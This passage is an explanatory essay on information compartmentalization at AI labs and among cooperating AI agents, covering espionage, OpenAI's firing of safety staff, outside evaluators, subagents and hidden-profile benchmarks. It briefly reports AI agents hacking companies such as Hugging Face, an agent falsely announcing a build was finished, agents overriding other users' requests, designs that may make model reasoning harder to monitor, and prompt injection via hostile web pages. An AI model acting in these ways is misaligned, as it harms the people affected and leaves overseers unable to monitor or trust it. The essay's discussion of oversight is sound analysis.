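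*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times article on the same trend. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Groves likewise refused to grant access on the basis of rank. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. The company said in the filing for its stock market listing that job applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them.

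Monitoring employees can partly replace restricting their access, because a company that can detect theft has less need to limit what honest employees see. This works better for files than for ideas, since logs can record that someone copied a terabyte of data but not what they remember.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) puts both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) attributes the scale to RAND and puts both below level three. Either rating is a strong reason to improve security, but compartmentalization is only one way to do so.

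There is therefore good evidence of danger, but it consists of vulnerabilities and attempted thefts. There is no public evidence in these cases that a foreign government obtained a training secret because too many employees knew it. A successful theft of that kind might go unnoticed for years, as Fuchs's did.

### What tenting costs research

The evidence that compartments slow research is weaker still. The Financial Times' sources said tenting had made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, but SiliconANGLE's summary includes no measurements. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." He was explaining why companies neglect security in general, so his remark suggests that executives expect security to slow work substantially, but it doesn't show by how much.

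Tenting did not stop OpenAI from finishing o1, a major advance, but nobody outside the company can tell whether more open discussion would have produced it sooner. A simple comparison of tented and open projects would be misleading, because a company tents its most important work and probably assigns some of its best people to it. An AI company could adapt the method Gross used for secret patents by admitting comparable teams to a project at different dates and recording how often they repeated each other's experiments.

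### Three researchers leave OpenAI

Compartments may also hide dangers from the people whose job is to find them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI hacked into several companies, including the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study AI risks, examine internal records of the attack. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the attack.

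OpenAI told CBS News that three researchers it had parted ways with had handled sensitive information outside company procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The former employees gave their side on social media and in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

| Employee | Relevant work | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
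|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and talks between companies on keeping models easy to monitor | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

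OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking about safety. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's statement that all three fired employees broke the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. According to an internal memo, the company does not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons for the firings, so outsiders cannot judge who is right, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

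If Wang's account is accurate, her case was a failure of least privilege. She had needed access to the executive's inbox for a particular task, and she still had it after the task ended. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

The letter's broader complaint is that employees no longer know what they may discuss with outsiders. Korbak says he followed the rules in place at the time, while the company was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation. FBI staff faced a similar problem before September 2001, and some withheld even information that the rules allowed them to share.

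The evidence that OpenAI's staff have become more cautious comes mainly from the three people the company dismissed. They note that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI. That suggests many staff felt free to speak publicly that summer, but there is no comparable count from after the dismissals.

Employees can also see a risk and still fail to get it addressed. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes two employees who warned top executives months before the agents' attacks. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. These employees had the relevant information and gave it to people with the power to act, so wider access would not have helped.

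### What outside evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might carry secrets to rivals.

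The negotiators were considering having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second rule would limit what one disloyal evaluator could leak. It would also keep anyone from comparing the companies directly and noticing, for instance, that two of them had dismissed the same warning sign as a fluke.

The hardest disputes concern facts that are both trade secrets and signs of danger. Safety researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. On 1 September The Information reported security concerns about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The three former employees deny leaking the story, which they say was about designs that may be harder to monitor. Evaluators need to know whether people can still follow the reasoning of a model that uses such a technique, but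 how the technique works is something a rival would like to learn.

Intelligence agencies use a tearline to share a report without its source, and the same method could settle some of these disputes. An evaluator could publish that a model's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to its behavior, but leave out the design change responsible. Readers could not check the cause, so they would have to trust the evaluator. They would have less reason to trust it if the company decided what to remove, because the company could cut an embarrassing finding along with a valuable one.

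The Hugging Face investigation is the best evidence for giving outsiders access. According to NPR, the report by METR and Redwood Research helped show how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. METR and Redwood Research called their investigation brief, and many safety researchers have asked for wider access.

Governments depend on the same arrangements unless they have their own right to inspect AI systems. Some experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards and laws, companies could dictate how others examine their systems. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, had already warned that companies' private development of AI was a serious threat to society. A model used only inside a company is especially hard to oversee, because officials cannot ask to have it tested if they do not know it exists.

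## AI agents that see only part of a task

Fear of theft is only one reason to keep workers from seeing a whole task. Developers of AI systems also divide work among limited-context workers, people or AI systems that each do one piece and see little of the rest. They do this because small pieces are easier to check and contain fewer distractions.

### Factored cognition and the ten-minute programmers

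Factored cognition is a proposal to solve hard problems entirely by dividing them among workers. Ought, an American research nonprofit, developed it in the late 2010s from ideas of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A worker receives a question, breaks it into smaller ones and passes those to other workers, who may divide them again. Each worker sees only one question and the answers that come back. The reasoning consists of short written steps, so a person can check any step instead of trusting an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow.

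Checking is essential because errors accumulate. Suppose each worker splits a question into five, and the splitting goes three levels deep. That takes 156 workers (1 + 5 + 25 + 125). If each is right 99 percent of the time and the final answer depends on all of them, the final answer will be right only 21 percent of the time (0.99¹⁵⁶). If checkers catch and correct nine errors in ten, that rises to 86 percent. But someone who checks steps one at a time will not notice when two of them contradict each other.

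Ought tested the idea with a relay of human programmers. Each worked on a mathematical puzzle for about ten minutes, then left the code and some notes for the next programmer, who had not seen the earlier work. One puzzle suggested for the relay starts from the number 41,063,625 (345³), whose digits can be arranged to form exactly three cubes, including the number itself. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can form exactly five.

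Ten minutes is enough to write code that sorts the digits of each cube, so that cubes with the same digits match. But if the first programmer's note says to stop when five cubes match, someone working only from the note might not check whether a larger cube has the same digits and makes six. Someone who had thought about the word "exactly" would keep checking.

The relay worked best on problems with a separable part. One participant recalled that a fast test for prime numbers was a clear intermediate step, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem. Another compared taking over a problem to returning to his own abandoned work and finding that he had not written down what to do next. Some programmers spent their turns tidying the notes for whoever came next, and some problems seemed too large for anyone to grasp in ten minutes.

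These are impressions from a small experiment. To measure how much the short turns hurt performance, researchers would have to compare relay teams with single programmers who had the same total time. But the handover problem is real, and it returned when AI systems began to do the work.

### Why a lead agent gives others separate contexts

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task using tools such as a search engine or a file editor. Everything it reads and writes takes up room in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. In its guide to Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic warns that the window fills up fast and that the model makes more mistakes as the window fills.

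A lead agent can save space in its context window by delegating. *Subagent* (Rijo, 2026) defines a subagent as an agent that handles one delegated task in its own context window and returns only a summary. *Subagents 入門* (Jasper, 2026), a Chinese summary of an Anthropic course, gives the example of finding which part of an unfamiliar program handles refunds. That might mean reading 15 files, when the lead agent needs only the answer. The subagent starts with little more than a description of its role and the lead agent's account of the task. The system discards the subagent's intermediate work afterwards, so the user cannot see how it reached its conclusion. Factored cognition, by contrast, divides work to make each step visible.

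Separation can also improve judgment. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a reviewer with a fresh context can criticize a design without contradicting its own work, because it did not choose the design.

None of these reasons involves secrecy. The lead agent may tell a subagent anything, but each extra fact takes up space, and the lead has to guess which facts will matter, much as the official does when deciding what Ruth, the invented pump engineer, needs to know.

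In a 2025 account of its research system, quoted by Willison, Anthropic wrote that the lead agent should give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, and guidance on which tools and sources to use. ZenML's summary adds clear boundaries for the task. When early versions of the lead agent wrote only a short instruction, subagents duplicated each other's work, left gaps or failed to find what they needed. Agents also distracted each other with too many updates.

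A lead agent can give a subagent an objective without explaining its purpose. For example, it can ask which part of a program handles refunds without mentioning that a customer has received the same refund twice. The subagent would then have no reason to report a suspicious line of code it came across while searching, though it might have done so if it had known about the customer.

Developers' reports disagree about how much this division helps. According to Rijo, Anthropic found that a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2 percent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of separate contexts, since a team can also read far more than one agent. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* says multi-agent systems are especially good at questions that branch in several independent directions.

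By October 2026 Anthropic was advising many customers to use fewer subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026) reports that in comparisons across several business deployments, a single agent that loaded instructions as needed frequently did better work than a set of subagents, often faster and at lower cost. Many companies had copied their organization chart by giving each department its own subagent. The article still recommends subagents when one agent's context becomes overloaded, when tasks can run in parallel, or when the agent struggles with conflicting instructions or too many tools. This result and the earlier one may both be right, because the models had improved since 2025 and the tasks were different.

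### Two computer-checked proofs of the same theorem

The best-documented case of AI agents losing context is a mathematics project from August 2026, in which dozens of Claude agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer could check line by line. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, says the agents also duplicated work. The group's software, Prove2Me, solved the problem. It kept a shared map of every statement to be proved and the smaller statements it depended on. Agents could see which pieces were ready to work on and search plain-language descriptions for results they could reuse. With Prove2Me, they finished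 in 11 days. The failed attempts supplied only about 7 percent of the substantive lines in the final proof.

Each agent still worked on a small piece but could now look up what the others had found. Prove2Me also let a computer check the work faster, so better sharing was not the only change.

Agents used this access to correct one another. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent reviewed a lemma that another had expected to take days. It noticed that the proposed proof relied on a theorem the project had rated as months of work. Finding that mistake required knowing both estimates. However, Claude itself chose most of the published excerpts, so they do not show how often agents missed such mistakes.

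Anthropic repeated the proof in November with 1,000 agents and much less guidance. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), their prompt listed 60 statements to prove, each with a one-line description, along with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 results from the earlier proof. One agent, the lead, was told to divide the problem and assign the parts. The other 999 were told to expect work from the lead and to ask it if a task was unclear.

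Each agent had its own sealed-off computer with no internet access, but all could use a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Like Los Alamos, the project was closed to the outside and fairly open within. The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model writes) as the first attempt and producing a proof a seventh as long. It also had a newer model and could build on the first attempt's results, so the improvement is only weak evidence about its way of sharing information. The experiment does show that a general-purpose database can do the job of specialized software, and that agents can organize a huge project when they can all see its state.

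Software projects have had similar results. An engineer at Cursor, which makes programming tools, asked a single agent to build a web browser, and it lost track of what it was doing. When the work was divided among several agents based on which parts depended on which, they produced more, but the results were not much better. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had more success with 16 agents working on one shared body of code. For about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, that could build the Linux operating system. Carlini emphasizes tests that show agents when they have gone wrong. A good test lets a worker see the effect of a fact without knowing the fact, much as the needle on a calutron did at Oak Ridge.

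### When the facts are split between models

Projects like these cannot show how much agents lose by having only some of the facts, because nobody ran them again with one agent that had all of them. Psychologists have a suitable test, called a hidden profile. Every member of a group receives the same facts, which favor a wrong answer, plus one fact that the others lack. Together, the private facts point to the right answer.

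*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents must choose where to send people in a flood. All four know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a massive fire has blocked the truck. Only North Hill is safe, and people can reach it by the driveway.

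The agents could discuss the choice freely, but nobody told them that their information differed. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 percent of the time. Before any discussion, accuracy was between 8 and 22 percent, depending on the model, which is roughly what to expect if the agents were forbidden to talk.

People also do badly on these tasks. On three of them, human participants were right 12.5 percent of the time before discussion and 38.5 percent afterwards, against 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. Groups using the model GPT-4.1 rose from under 1 percent to 23.3 percent, against 73.3 percent with all the facts. Dividing the facts therefore reduced the models' accuracy more than the people's. *Consilience* (2026), a follow-up on communication between agents, cites a 2012 review of many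 human experiments, which found that groups spend much more time discussing what everyone knows than what only one member knows.

Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated, using 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Another agent summarized each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gave one or two important facts and a reason the favorite might be wrong | 80.0% | 72.7% |
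| Each agent had to reveal everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The models could combine the facts almost perfectly once they had them. They failed because individual agents did not mention facts that only they knew, and the group often agreed on the obvious answer before those facts came up. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups told to share everything still scored only 46.7 percent. A fixed procedure worked much better and did not require the agents to know which facts were missing.

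Larger groups seemed to do worse. Discussion improved the score by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Most group sizes had only five to seven tasks, though, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

An ordinary team would lose less from dividing information than these scores suggest. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of HiddenBench's tasks, and the researchers kept only those in which an agent with all the facts usually succeeded and an agent with only its own share usually failed. In most real work, the facts that everyone knows do not point so firmly to a wrong answer, but a manager cannot tell in advance when they do.

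Newer models do better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports 400 trials per model in which four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Groups of the company's Mythos 5 model voted for the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups of its other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100 percent, about 15 points higher than the best groups.

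### Agents that can see each other's results

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave teams of identical agents a shared folder so they could learn from each other while they worked, and compared them with the best result from agents working alone. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, a team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working alone. In a contest to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits, four agents sharing their findings produced a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best solitary agent and 2,461 for the best human entry.

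This is close to a direct measurement of what workers lose when they cannot see other groups' findings. But Park and colleagues found that agents working alone could do better than agents that shared findings when computing power was short or there was no clear way to measure progress. Reading another agent's notes takes time, and without a reliable score an agent cannot tell a breakthrough from a mistake that will mislead the others.

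Anthropic also compared two ways of searching for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In one, 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned area. The forum group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, so the forum group found about three times as many per token. But roughly half of its flaws lay outside the assigned areas, and inside those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. Most of the advantage therefore came from letting agents choose where to look, and the forum may have added little. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so each also found flaws that the other missed.

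Agents built on the same model tend to think alike, more than human colleagues do. In another of the company's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their work exactly the same name. If one of twenty copies of a model reading the same report misses the point, the rest probably will too. Giving the agents different information should make them less alike, which is a reason to keep some contexts separate, as long as the agents later compare what they found.

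Dividing agents by the person they serve can also do harm. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Agents sometimes overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. For the food orders, requiring an agent to read its messages before placing the order fixed more failures than running the task again. The information had already reached these agents, just as the cable about a hijacker's flight had reached the CIA unit that did not act on it.

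### Limiting an agent's data to protect privacy

An agent that handles a user's personal business can leak private information, either by mistake or because instructions on a hostile web page trick it. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access it needs. Anthropic lists keeping permissions separate among the things subagents do well. One subagent could read a user's mail, while another that deals with outsiders receives only selected facts from that mail.

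When an AI assistant has to book a dental appointment, a filter might give it the patient's name, telephone number and free afternoons, and withhold the rest of the mailbox. If a fraudulent booking page asks for bank details, the assistant has none to give. But the filter may also withhold a letter about an allergy to anesthetic, and the assistant will have no reason to ask for it.

Small errors in the filter add up. If a task needs three private facts and the filter wrongly withholds each one 5 percent of the time, about 14 percent of tasks will lack at least one (1 − 0.95³). A fair test would run the same tasks with and without the filter and count the leaks and the tasks completed, because a filter that withheld everything would leak nothing. It would also have to separate tasks that stopped because a fact was missing from tasks that went wrong without anyone noticing, such as an appointment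 booked without mention of the allergy.

### Motivation, reasons and other workers' findings

People who know the purpose of a job may work harder at it, as the online workers who labeled tumor cells did. There is little reason to expect the same of an AI agent, which does not work for small payments and cannot leave for something more interesting. Agents have sometimes stopped too soon for reasons other than not knowing the purpose. Cursor's lone agent knew what it was trying to build but kept announcing success when it was far from finished. The lead agent on the Fermat proof knew what it was trying to prove, and Anthropic's system still sent it 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue.

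Knowing the purpose of a task can still help an agent make better choices. Researchers could separate this effect from motivation by giving two groups of agents the same instructions, telling only one group what the work was for, and comparing both the kinds of mistakes they made and how much work they did.

Giving an AI agent the technical reasons for an instruction probably helps for much the same reason it did at Oak Ridge, where engineers who understood the danger could spot it in a new design. Anthropic advises users to explain their instructions. For example, it says a ban on ellipses works better if the user adds that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. A model that knows this can also avoid other symbols the program would stumble over. This is a developer's advice, not an experiment, but the benefit it describes does not depend on the model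 being enthusiastic.

Modern models can also work out some reasons for themselves. During the first Fermat proof, an agent used general mathematics to work out why a statement excluded the prime number 2. An AI system at wartime Oak Ridge with today's public knowledge would have needed to be told how many boxes stood on the other side of the wall, but not that water makes enriched uranium more dangerous.

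Extra instructions are not always useful either. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the standing instructions from Claude Code for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its programming tests. Some of the old instructions had contradicted one another. A model that can infer more gains less from general guidance, but it still needs to be given the results of another agent's recent work, because they are not in its training data.

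Losing other workers' findings therefore harms AI agents' work more than losing any other context. The hidden-profile tests separate the effect of this loss from that of motivation, because the same models nearly always succeeded when they had every fact. The loss is similar enough in human groups that some remedies may work for both, such as requiring each member to contribute a fact before anyone votes.
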